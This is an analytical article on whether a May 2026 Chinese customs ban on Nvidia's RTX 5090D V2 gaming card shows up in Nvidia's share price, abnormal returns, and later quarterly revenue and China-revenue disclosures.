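The table lists Nvidia's closing prices, from StatMuse (2026), alongside the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which covers 30 chip companies. The index figures come mainly from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) and Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 5/21/2026* (2026). Those for May 22 come from *U.S. Market Close Daily* (2026).

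| Date | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Chip index | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 14 | $235.74 (+4.4%) | 7,501.24 (+0.8%) | +0.5% | Reuters reports US clearance for H200 sales |
| May 15 | $225.32 (−4.4%) | 7,408.50 (−1.2%) | about −3.8% | Customs lists the card; earliest date for the first rumour |
| May 18 | $222.32 (−1.3%) | 7,403.05 (−0.1%) | −2.5% | |
| May 19 | $220.61 (−0.8%) | 7,353.61 (−0.7%) | flat | Financial Times report, hour unknown |
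| May 20 | $223.47 (+1.3%) | 7,432.97 (+1.1%) | +4.5% | Report known before trading; results after the close |
| May 21 | $219.51 (−1.8%) | 7,445.72 (+0.2%) | +0.8% (technology sector) | First trading day after results |
| May 22 | $215.33 (−1.9%) | 7,473.47 (+0.4%) | +2.0% | |

Two entries in the chip column are approximate. The May 15 figure is calculated from the index's changes on the other four days and the 1.6% weekly loss reported in Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026). The May 21 figure, from Google Finance (2026), is for technology companies in general.

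The first rumour, which Mujtaba relayed from HKEPC, is undated but probably appeared on May 15 at the earliest.

The time of the Financial Times report matters more because it determines which day to test. Accounts differ on whether it appeared on May 19 or May 20. If it came out after New York trading closed at 4 p.m. on May 19, investors could first react on May 20, when the shares rose. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for May 19 (2026), posted 25 minutes after the close, discussed chip stocks at some length but did not mention the ban, which slightly favours May 20 as the day to test.

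### Removing the market's movement

Most shares rise and fall with the market, so a raw price change says little about any one piece of news. An abnormal return is the part of the change that the market's movement does not explain:

abnormal return = Nvidia's return − (beta × the market's return)

Beta measures how strongly a share usually responds to the market. A share with a beta of 1 tends to move as far as the market, and one with a beta of 2 tends to move twice as far. Analysts normally estimate beta from months of past prices. The table instead shows results for betas of 1 and 2, then compares Nvidia directly with the chip index.

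| | May 19 | May 20 | May 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's return | −0.77% | +1.30% | −1.77% |
| S&P 500's return | −0.67% | +1.08% | +0.17% |
| Abnormal return, beta of 1 | −0.1% | +0.2% | −1.9% |
| Abnormal return, beta of 2 | +0.6% | −0.9% | −2.1% |
| Nvidia's return minus the chip index's | −0.8% | −3.2% | −2.6% (technology sector) |

With a beta of 1, almost none of Nvidia's May 19 fall remains, because the market fell by nearly as much. With a beta of 2, Nvidia did better than expected that day. On May 20, it did better than expected with a beta of 1 but worse with a beta of 2. The results for both days depend more on the choice of benchmark than on any plausible effect of the ban.

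If wider market moves hid a reaction to the ban, it was most likely on May 20, when Nvidia trailed the chip index by 3.2 points. But chip stocks rebounded as a group that day, with AMD up 8.1% and Intel up 7.4%, and Nvidia had less to recover because it had lost only about half as much as the index on May 18. Nvidia also trailed the index by 3.9 points on May 22, when the ban was no longer news. Investors seem to have been moving money from Nvidia into other hardware companies that week, which is how *U.S. Market Close Daily* explained the May 22 gap.

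Nvidia's abnormal return for May 21 is negative whichever benchmark is used, so market movements do not explain the fall. The cause was probably specific to Nvidia, but it may not have been the ban, because investors had just received the company's results, forecast and plans for buybacks and dividends, all newer than the ban.

None of these figures is unusual for Nvidia's shares, which moved by more than 0.77% on 15 of the 18 trading days from April 21 to May 14, and by more than 1.77% on eight of them. Daily returns over those 18 days had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 2.7%. A common statistical test requires a move of about two standard deviations, or about 5.4% here. Removing the volatility that came from the overall market would lower that threshold, but not nearly enough to detect an effect of a few tenths of a percent.

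Measuring from an earlier date gives a much larger loss. From the May 14 close to the May 20 close, Nvidia fell 5.2% and the S&P 500 fell 0.9%. With a beta of 1, the abnormal return is −4.3%, or about $245 billion of market value. That period includes the listing, the rumour and the Financial Times report, but it also begins when investors' hopes for the Beijing summit were highest.

### The summit and the bond market

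Nvidia's shares rose 2.3% on May 13, after Bloomberg reported that Huang would join Trump's trip. CommBank's *Wall Street hits fresh highs after Beijing talks* (2026) attributed a further 4.4% rise the next day to US approval of H200 sales to Chinese companies.

Investors had other reasons to buy Nvidia on May 14. UBS had raised its price target for the stock from $245 to $275, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for May 14, 2026. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had reported strong demand from AI data centers. The gain added about $240 billion to Nvidia's market value, while the reported H200 permissions covered a total of about $20 billion in sales, before any costs. Either investors were hoping for far more than those permissions, or much of the gain was unrelated to China.

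The shares lost all of that gain on May 15, the day customs listed the card and Huang left Beijing without approval for the H200. The China news may explain little of the drop, because the chip index also fell about 3.8%, only about 0.6 points less than Nvidia. The yield on ten-year US government bonds also jumped from 4.46% to 4.59% that day. Higher yields make profits that are years away worth less today, which hurts the shares of fast-growing companies most.

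Disappointment over the H200 may still have contributed. But the H200 would be a separate loss from the gaming card, and investors could have been disappointed about it without knowing that the card was banned.

### A $41 billion fall and a card that earns far less

At the May 18 close, Nvidia's 24.2 billion shares were worth about $5.4 trillion. The next day's fall of $1.71 a share removed about $41 billion of market value, and the fall after the results removed about $96 billion.

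At a 60% margin, the card's estimated sales of $100 million to $500 million a quarter would earn Nvidia roughly $0.2 billion to $1.0 billion a year after tax. A share price reflects profits expected over many years, so the comparison with $41 billion depends on how long the card would have kept selling. The first case in the table assumes two more years of sales. The second assumes that Nvidia loses the profit forever, and values the loss at 30 times one year's profit. Nvidia's share price was about the same multiple of four times its latest quarterly earnings per share.

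| | Low sales estimate | High sales estimate |
|---|---|---|
| After-tax profit per year | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Two years of lost profit | $0.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| As a share of market value | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Permanent loss, at 30 times profit | $6 billion | $30 billion |
| As a share of market value | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The permanent case overstates the loss from banning one model of gaming card, because Nvidia would have replaced that model within a few years anyway. It better fits a permanent exclusion from China's high-end gaming market, which customs had not imposed.

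The card would have needed sales of about $10 billion a quarter for two years of lost profit to justify a $41 billion fall in market value. That is more than the $7.07 billion Nvidia's entire Graphics segment brought in worldwide.

The calculation also shows that the share price moves too much from day to day to be a good measure of the ban's effect. An average daily move of 2.2% is worth about $120 billion, four times the highest figure in the table and 300 times the lowest. If the ban lowered the shares by 0.04% on May 20, they would have closed about nine cents higher without it, on a day when the price ranged from $220.50 to $226.13.

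Including the ban's possible effect on expectations for the H200 changes this little. The earlier example put that effect at about 0.3% of the value of a share, using a sales figure of $14 billion. Farhath reported that the investment bank KeyBanc gave the $14 billion estimate in the week of the results, so the figure Asia Times attributed to unnamed analysts may have come from KeyBanc.

The price data are about as consistent with a loss of $30 billion as with no loss, so the lack of a visible reaction doesn't show that the ban cost Nvidia nothing. Investors may also have expected something like the ban after months of Chinese pressure on Nvidia's customers, in which case the share price already reflected part of the loss.

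### How news outlets explained the falls

*Nvidia (NVDA) Faces Gaming Chip Ban in China Amid High-Stakes Trump Summit* (2026), which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted from the site Blockonomi, said the shares declined 0.77% "following the revelation" of the ban. That figure equals the change over the whole May 19 session, including any trading before the Financial Times report. The article also dated that report to Friday, the day of the listing. It offered no evidence that the ban caused the fall.

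Zakomoldina covered the same news on May 20 and reported that the shares were up 2% ahead of the results. A writer could therefore report either a fall or a gain alongside the ban, depending on which day's price they used.

Reporters who covered the whole market on May 19 had a better explanation. *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 5/19/2026* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by 560 The Answer, attributed the decline to rising bond yields, which it traced to worries about inflation and the war with Iran. The 30-year yield reached its highest level in almost 20 years that day. Sharecast News' *US close* (2026) added that investors were cautious before Nvidia's results. Alphabet and Amazon each fell about 2.1%, more than Nvidia, though neither had a financial interest in a Chinese gaming card.

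The rise on May 20 is also easy to explain without China. Oil and bond yields fell sharply after Trump said talks with Iran were in their "final stages", and investors were buying chip shares before Nvidia reported. The broker XTB had warned that morning that Nvidia could permanently lose part of the Chinese market because of the ban. Small investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Farhath reported that sentiment about Nvidia on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, went from "bullish" to "extremely bullish" over the 24 hours around the news.

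The causes of the fall on May 21 are harder to separate. *NVDA FY2027-Q1 earnings* (2026) attributed it to high growth expectations and to Nvidia's assumption that it would sell no AI chips to Chinese data centers. It labelled this an interpretation and gave no evidence beyond the forecast and the share price. The China explanation is weak because the assumption was not new and did not cover gaming cards.

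High expectations are a better-supported explanation. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for the morning of May 21 (2026) noted that the shares had risen 35% since late March, so investors had probably already paid for another strong quarter. Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Dow Marks Record Close as Bond Yields, Oil Prices Retreat* (2026) also suggested that the results had done little to surprise investors.

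Wealth Professional, citing CNBC, reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen after each of the last three earnings reports. The earlier falls happened without this ban, so the shares can drop after good results for other reasons. The pattern is short, however, and if rises and falls were equally likely, three falls in a row would happen by chance one time in eight.

Even the market's reaction to an earlier Chinese order is hard to use as a benchmark. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reported that the shares fell 3% on September 17, 2025, after the order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D. Axios described that order as a broader ban on Nvidia's AI chips, so investors may have been reacting to a much larger expected loss.

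Neither Farhath nor Zakomoldina reported any movement in Chinese chip shares. Huawei is not publicly traded, so it has no share price. Cambricon trades in Shanghai, where the May 20 session opened at 9:30 p.m. New York time on May 19. A test of its shares would also depend on when the report came out.

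## Checking the estimates against later results

Nvidia beat its revenue forecast in both quarters after the ban, and sales in the category that includes gaming cards rose in both. These results make a loss of $2 billion a quarter very unlikely, but they don't show whether Nvidia lost $100 million or nothing, because nobody knows what it would have sold without the ban.

Revenue from China-headquartered customers is the figure most likely to mislead, because Nvidia classifies it by the location of the buyer's head office and it doesn't measure what entered China. Its 73% rise in the quarter when the ban began therefore doesn't show that the ban did no harm.

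### Forecasts and outcomes

The quarters ending July 26 and October 25 are the first tests of the estimates, assuming that customs kept enforcing the ban. The July figures below come from the quarterly filing that Nvidia (2026) published on August 26, and the October figures come from its November 17 results release.

| | Quarter to April 26 | Quarter to July 26 | Quarter to October 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
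| Days under the ban | 0 | 73 | 91 |
| Revenue forecast | $78.0 billion | $91.0 billion | $108.0 billion |
| Revenue reported | $81.6 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Amount above forecast | $3.6 billion (4.6%) | $5.2 billion (5.7%) | $7.8 billion (7.3%) |
| Estimated card sales lost | none | $0.08–0.4 billion | $0.1–0.5 billion |

Both later results exceeded the top of Nvidia's 2% margin. Data centers accounted for nearly all of the growth, with revenue rising by $13.8 billion in the July quarter and $18.6 billion in the October quarter. Edge Computing revenue rose by $0.8 billion and about $1.0 billion in the same quarters.

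Nvidia may not have allowed for the ban in its $91.0 billion forecast. It made its $108.0 billion forecast three months after the ban began and presumably had already left out the lost card sales, so beating that forecast is no evidence of what the ban cost.

Nvidia doesn't forecast earnings per share, but the other parts of its forecasts imply a figure. For the quarter to July, Nvidia expected a 75.0% gross margin and $8.3 billion of non-GAAP operating expenses:

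1. A 75.0% margin on $91.0 billion of revenue is $68.25 billion of gross profit.
2. Subtracting operating expenses leaves $59.95 billion.
3. After 17% tax, that is about $49.8 billion, or $2.05 for each of 24.3 billion shares.

Nvidia reported $2.22, about 17 cents more than this calculation gives. Interest and other income, which the calculation leaves out, accounts for only about one cent of the difference. For the quarter to October, the same method gives $2.43, and Nvidia reported $2.68.

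At a 60% margin, the lost card sales would have reduced July-quarter earnings by 0.2 to 0.8 cents a share. Nvidia's share buybacks offset at least that much. They reduced the average number of shares from 24.39 billion in the April quarter to 24.29 billion in the July quarter, which by itself raised earnings per share by about one cent.

### What gaming revenue can rule out

The loss would be easier to detect in Edge Computing revenue than in Nvidia's total revenue because Edge Computing is much smaller. Its revenue in the October quarter was $8.2 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, got the same figure by subtracting Data Center revenue from the total.

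| | Quarter to April 26 | Quarter to July 26 | Quarter to October 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Computing revenue | $6.37 billion | $7.20 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Change from previous quarter | +10% | +13% | +14% |
| Change from a year earlier | +29% | +27% | +42% |
| Graphics segment revenue | $7.07 billion | $7.92 billion | about $9.0 billion (estimate) |

The October figure for Graphics is an estimate because Nvidia publishes segment revenue in its quarterly filings, not its results releases. Graphics revenue was 10% to 11% higher than Edge Computing revenue in each of the two earlier quarters, and the estimate assumes the same ratio.

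The ban could have reduced Nvidia's revenue even though sales in these categories grew. If Nvidia would have sold $7.6 billion of Edge Computing products without the ban and sold $7.2 billion with it, the ban cost it $400 million in revenue, even though it still reported a 13% increase.

Growth rates can still show which losses are implausible. The table adds several possible losses back to the July-quarter figure and shows how fast Edge Computing would have had to grow without the ban. The last two rows use The Next Web's "low-single-digit percentage" of revenue, scaled down to cover 73 days.

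| Sales lost in the July quarter | Edge Computing without the ban | Growth from the April quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.20 billion | 13% |
| $80 million | $7.28 billion | 14% |
| $400 million | $7.60 billion | 19% |
| $655 million (1% of revenue) | $7.85 billion | 23% |
| $1.96 billion (3% of revenue) | $9.16 billion | 44% |

In the other quarters since April 2025, Edge Computing never grew by more than about 14%. Growth of 19% in three months would therefore have been unusual but possible, while 44% would have been extraordinary, especially when high memory prices were holding back consumer PC sales. This makes the lower half of the estimated range slightly more likely.

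These losses are net of any sales that Nvidia recovered by using the same chips or memory in other Edge Computing products. A small net loss could therefore mean either that few people were buying the banned card or that Nvidia found other uses for the parts. Nvidia's August statement that it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints" gives some support to the second explanation, although the statement was about data-center systems.

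Comparing the July and October quarters is much less useful, because the ban was already in force for most of the July quarter and covered all of the October quarter. The 18 extra days under the ban in the October quarter would add only $20 million to $100 million to the loss. The $1.0 billion increase between the two quarters mostly reflects other products.

Nvidia attributed its July-quarter growth to workstations, and slower consumer PC sales to memory and system prices. It had given the same two explanations for the April quarter, before the ban. For the July quarter it described slower PC "sales" instead of slower "demand", but this change is too little evidence to conclude that the ban reduced PC sales. A ban can reduce sales without reducing demand, but Nvidia also made the same change of wording for workstations.

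### A slowdown in Graphics that looks like a ban

One change in the July accounts, slower growth in graphics revenue, does look like the effect of a ban. Graphics revenue was 58% higher than a year earlier in the April quarter, but only 46% higher in the July quarter. If it had kept growing at 58%, it would have reached $8.55 billion, about $630 million more than Nvidia reported. This $630 million gap is above the estimated range for the card.

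Graphics revenue jumped 21% between the April and July quarters of 2025, when Nvidia's current generation of gaming cards was still new. Year-over-year growth in the July 2026 quarter is therefore measured against a much higher base than growth in the April 2026 quarter.

The same test on Edge Computing gives a shortfall of only about $70 million. The two categories overlap so much that a method that estimates a loss of $630 million in one and $70 million in the other is not reliable enough to measure the loss from a single card.

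The Graphics segment's profit suggests that the ban did not cause a large loss. Operating profit rose by about $960 million, from $2.94 billion to $3.90 billion, as revenue rose by $857 million and costs fell by about $100 million. The segment's operating margin rose from 42% to 49%.

The segment's estimated gross margin rises from 61% to about 66% when recalculated with the July figures. If the banned card also had a 66% margin, losing $500 million of sales would cost 1.1 cents a share instead of 1.0. But growth in workstation sales probably raised the segment's average margin, so 66% may not apply to a gaming card.

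The accounts also contain no sign of a large write-off of unsold cards. Nvidia's provisions for excess stock and purchase commitments were $985 million in the July quarter, slightly less than the $1.1 billion before the ban. That total could easily include the $56 million write-off in the earlier example, but it is too small to include a charge on the scale of the $4.5 billion for the H20.

### Why the Chinese customer figure rose 73%

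Revenue from China-headquartered customers rose from $4.55 billion in the April quarter to $7.88 billion in the July quarter. In its August filing, Nvidia gave no reason for the increase. No figure for the October quarter has appeared in coverage of the November results, so it is unclear whether the rise continued.

The other lines in the same disclosure show how little these numbers reveal about where customers use the equipment:

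| Head office of the direct customer | Quarter to April 26 | Quarter to July 26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $63.77 billion | $60.07 billion | −$3.70 billion |
| Taiwan | $12.01 billion | $26.99 billion | +$14.98 billion |
| China (including Hong Kong) | $4.55 billion | $7.88 billion | +$3.33 billion |
| Other | $1.29 billion | $1.28 billion | −$0.01 billion |

The more than twofold rise in Nvidia's Taiwanese revenue does not reflect an equal rise in Taiwan's use of its equipment. Nvidia's revenue is grouped by the country of the direct customer, which can be a card maker, a distributor or a manufacturer that assembles servers for other companies. Many of those manufacturers are Taiwanese. When an American cloud company has one of them buy the processors instead of ordering them itself, the revenue moves from the American line to the Taiwanese line, though the finished servers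 may still go to Texas.

Something like this probably happened between the April and July quarters. Revenue from American customers fell 6%, although revenue from Hyperscale customers, the category for the largest cloud and internet companies, rose 13%. Nvidia listed three direct customers that each provided at least 16% of its revenue in the April quarter, but only one in the July quarter.

The Chinese line can shift in the same way. It includes sales to Chinese manufacturers that build servers for customers in other countries and to Chinese internet companies that equip data centers abroad.

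Nvidia's other disclosures narrow down what could have caused the $3.33 billion increase:

- Shipments to China of Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, were less than 1% of Data Center revenue. That is at most $0.89 billion.
- Graphics revenue rose by $0.86 billion worldwide, including every gaming and workstation card sold outside China.
- Even if Chinese customers accounted for all of both amounts, about $1.6 billion of the increase would remain.

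The rest most likely came from other data-center equipment, such as networking products, or from purchases for use outside China. Nvidia could also have sold more workstation cards to Chinese customers and fewer to everyone else. Such a shift is possible because Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation processors in a year, according to the Financial Times.

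Nvidia wrote in the same filing that it was still "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's AI data centers, so the increase does not mean it had returned to them. It may also have lost gaming sales despite the increase. For example, if Chinese card makers would have bought another $300 million of processors for the RTX 5090D V2 without the ban, the figure would have been $8.18 billion, and growth would have been 80% instead of 73%.

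### Old and new definitions of Chinese revenue

Nvidia used to assign revenue to countries by the customer's billing location, and reported $5.5 billion from China for the quarter to April 2025 on that basis. It now uses the location of the customer's head office, which raises the China figure for that quarter to $9.66 billion, although total sales are the same.

When a Chinese internet company has Nvidia bill its Singapore office, the old method counts the sale as Singaporean and the new one counts it as Chinese. A purchase that an American company bills to its Hong Kong office moves the other way, from Chinese to American. The $4.1 billion gap is the net result of all such cases.

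Old press reports still contain the $5.5 billion figure, so it is easy to compare it with a newer one by mistake:

| Earlier quarter | China revenue | Change to $7.88 billion in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, by billing location | $5.5 billion | +43% |
| April 2025, by head office | $9.66 billion | −18% |
| July 2025, by head office | $3.99 billion | +98% |
| April 2026, by head office | $4.55 billion | +73% |

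The first row mixes the two methods, which makes a decline look like strong growth. The method also affects how large Nvidia's other Chinese business appears. Excluding $4.6 billion of H20 sales, Chinese revenue in the April 2025 quarter was $0.9 billion under the old method and $5.1 billion under the new one.

The quarter to July 2025 is the best comparison because the same definition applies and Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers that quarter. Revenue from China-headquartered customers almost doubled over the following year, but Nvidia's total revenue rose by 106%, so their share of the total fell slightly, from 8.5% to 8.2%.

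Their share in the April 2026 quarter had been unusually low, at 5.6%, so much of the 73% increase may be a recovery from one weak quarter. Quarterly swings of several billion dollars could also hide the lost sales of a gaming card, which would be many times smaller.

### Chinese demand outside China

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without the sales counting toward Nvidia's China revenue. If a Chinese AI developer rents computing power from a cloud company in another country, Nvidia's direct customer is the cloud company or the manufacturer that built its servers. Nvidia records the sale under the country where that customer has its head office.

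Buying restricted chips abroad is harder than renting them. Since October 2023, US licence requirements have applied to buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Nvidia. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rules just by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. In August, Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which could stop cloud companies from serving such customers.

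Several changes after May affected these routes. US officials clarified how the rules apply to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and Nvidia shortened its list of approved buyers in Asia. In November, after the October quarter had ended, the United States introduced a licence rule for Southeast Asia. That rule can't explain any of the results above, but it could affect the quarter to January 2027.

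None of these measures targeted the RTX 5090D V2, which needed no US licence. But they may have increased the number of cards Chinese companies would have bought without the ban, because a developer who can't get restricted chips abroad has more reason to buy a weaker card that is legal to import. If so, sales before the ban understate what Nvidia would have sold afterwards without it.

The rise in black-market prices by late June also suggests that Chinese demand was strong. The ban may have contributed to the rise by cutting off a legal alternative. But stronger demand for AI computing, tighter enforcement against smuggling and the worldwide memory shortage could also have raised prices, and the available figures are not enough to separate these effects.

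If demand for the banned card would have risen by half without the ban, the top of the estimated range would rise from $500 million to $750 million a quarter, or about 1.5 cents a share at a 60% margin. But it is doubtful that Nvidia would have had enough chips and memory to meet that demand in the autumn, when it was reportedly halting production of the global RTX 5090.

### What China let in after May

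Nvidia had earned nothing from its H200 licences when it reported in May, but in August it disclosed that it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments" and that the Chinese government had restricted the rest. At $27,000 a chip, the maximum of $0.89 billion for the July quarter would equal about 33,000 chips, or 4% of the 750,000 that Washington had reportedly cleared.

These sales were also less profitable than Nvidia's usual business. In May, Nvidia had left open whether it could pass the tariff on to customers, but it later wrote that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff." It therefore bore the full 25%, as assumed in the earlier example of H200 profits. At a 50% margin, $0.89 billion of sales would add at most 1.5 cents to earnings per share.

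Nvidia also recorded a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of the fiscal year. That is about 1.4 cents a share after tax, more than Nvidia was likely to lose on the gaming card in a full quarter. H200 sales and the charge each affect profit by about as much as the ban does, so the ban's effect is even harder to find in total earnings.

The opening was brief, because Nvidia announced in November that it would stop selling the chip in China.

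As of early December 2026, no one had reported that customs had allowed the RTX 5090D V2 back in. Nvidia wrote in its August filing that at the end of July it could ship "uncontrolled products to China, such as gaming and workstation GPUs". This doesn't show that the card was allowed back in, because "uncontrolled" refers to US export rules and Nvidia had used nearly the same sentence in May. The sentence was still true in general because the RTX 5080 remained on sale.

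Nvidia again did not mention the ban in August. The listing had been only days old in May, which could explain the first omission but not the second. The August omission is therefore better evidence that Nvidia considered the loss too small to report, but even a $400 million loss would have been only 0.4% of the quarter's revenue and might also have gone unreported.

### The forecast for the quarter to January 2027

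TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reprints Nvidia's fourth-quarter forecast of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%. The forecast still assumes no Data Center compute revenue from China. As in May, that assumption does not cover gaming cards.

The quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so $130.0 billion is equivalent to about $120.7 billion in a normal quarter. The extra week also raises a loss of $500 million a quarter to about $540 million. The forecast's margin of error is $3.9 billion in either direction, about seven times that loss.

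Profit will be an even poorer guide to the ban's effect. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9% to between 71% and 72%, which would reduce gross profit by $3.8 billion to $5.1 billion at the forecast revenue. Blackwood cited memory costs and the growing share of complete systems, which combine components with different costs. By comparison, losing $540 million of card sales at a 60% margin would reduce gross profit by about $0.3 billion.
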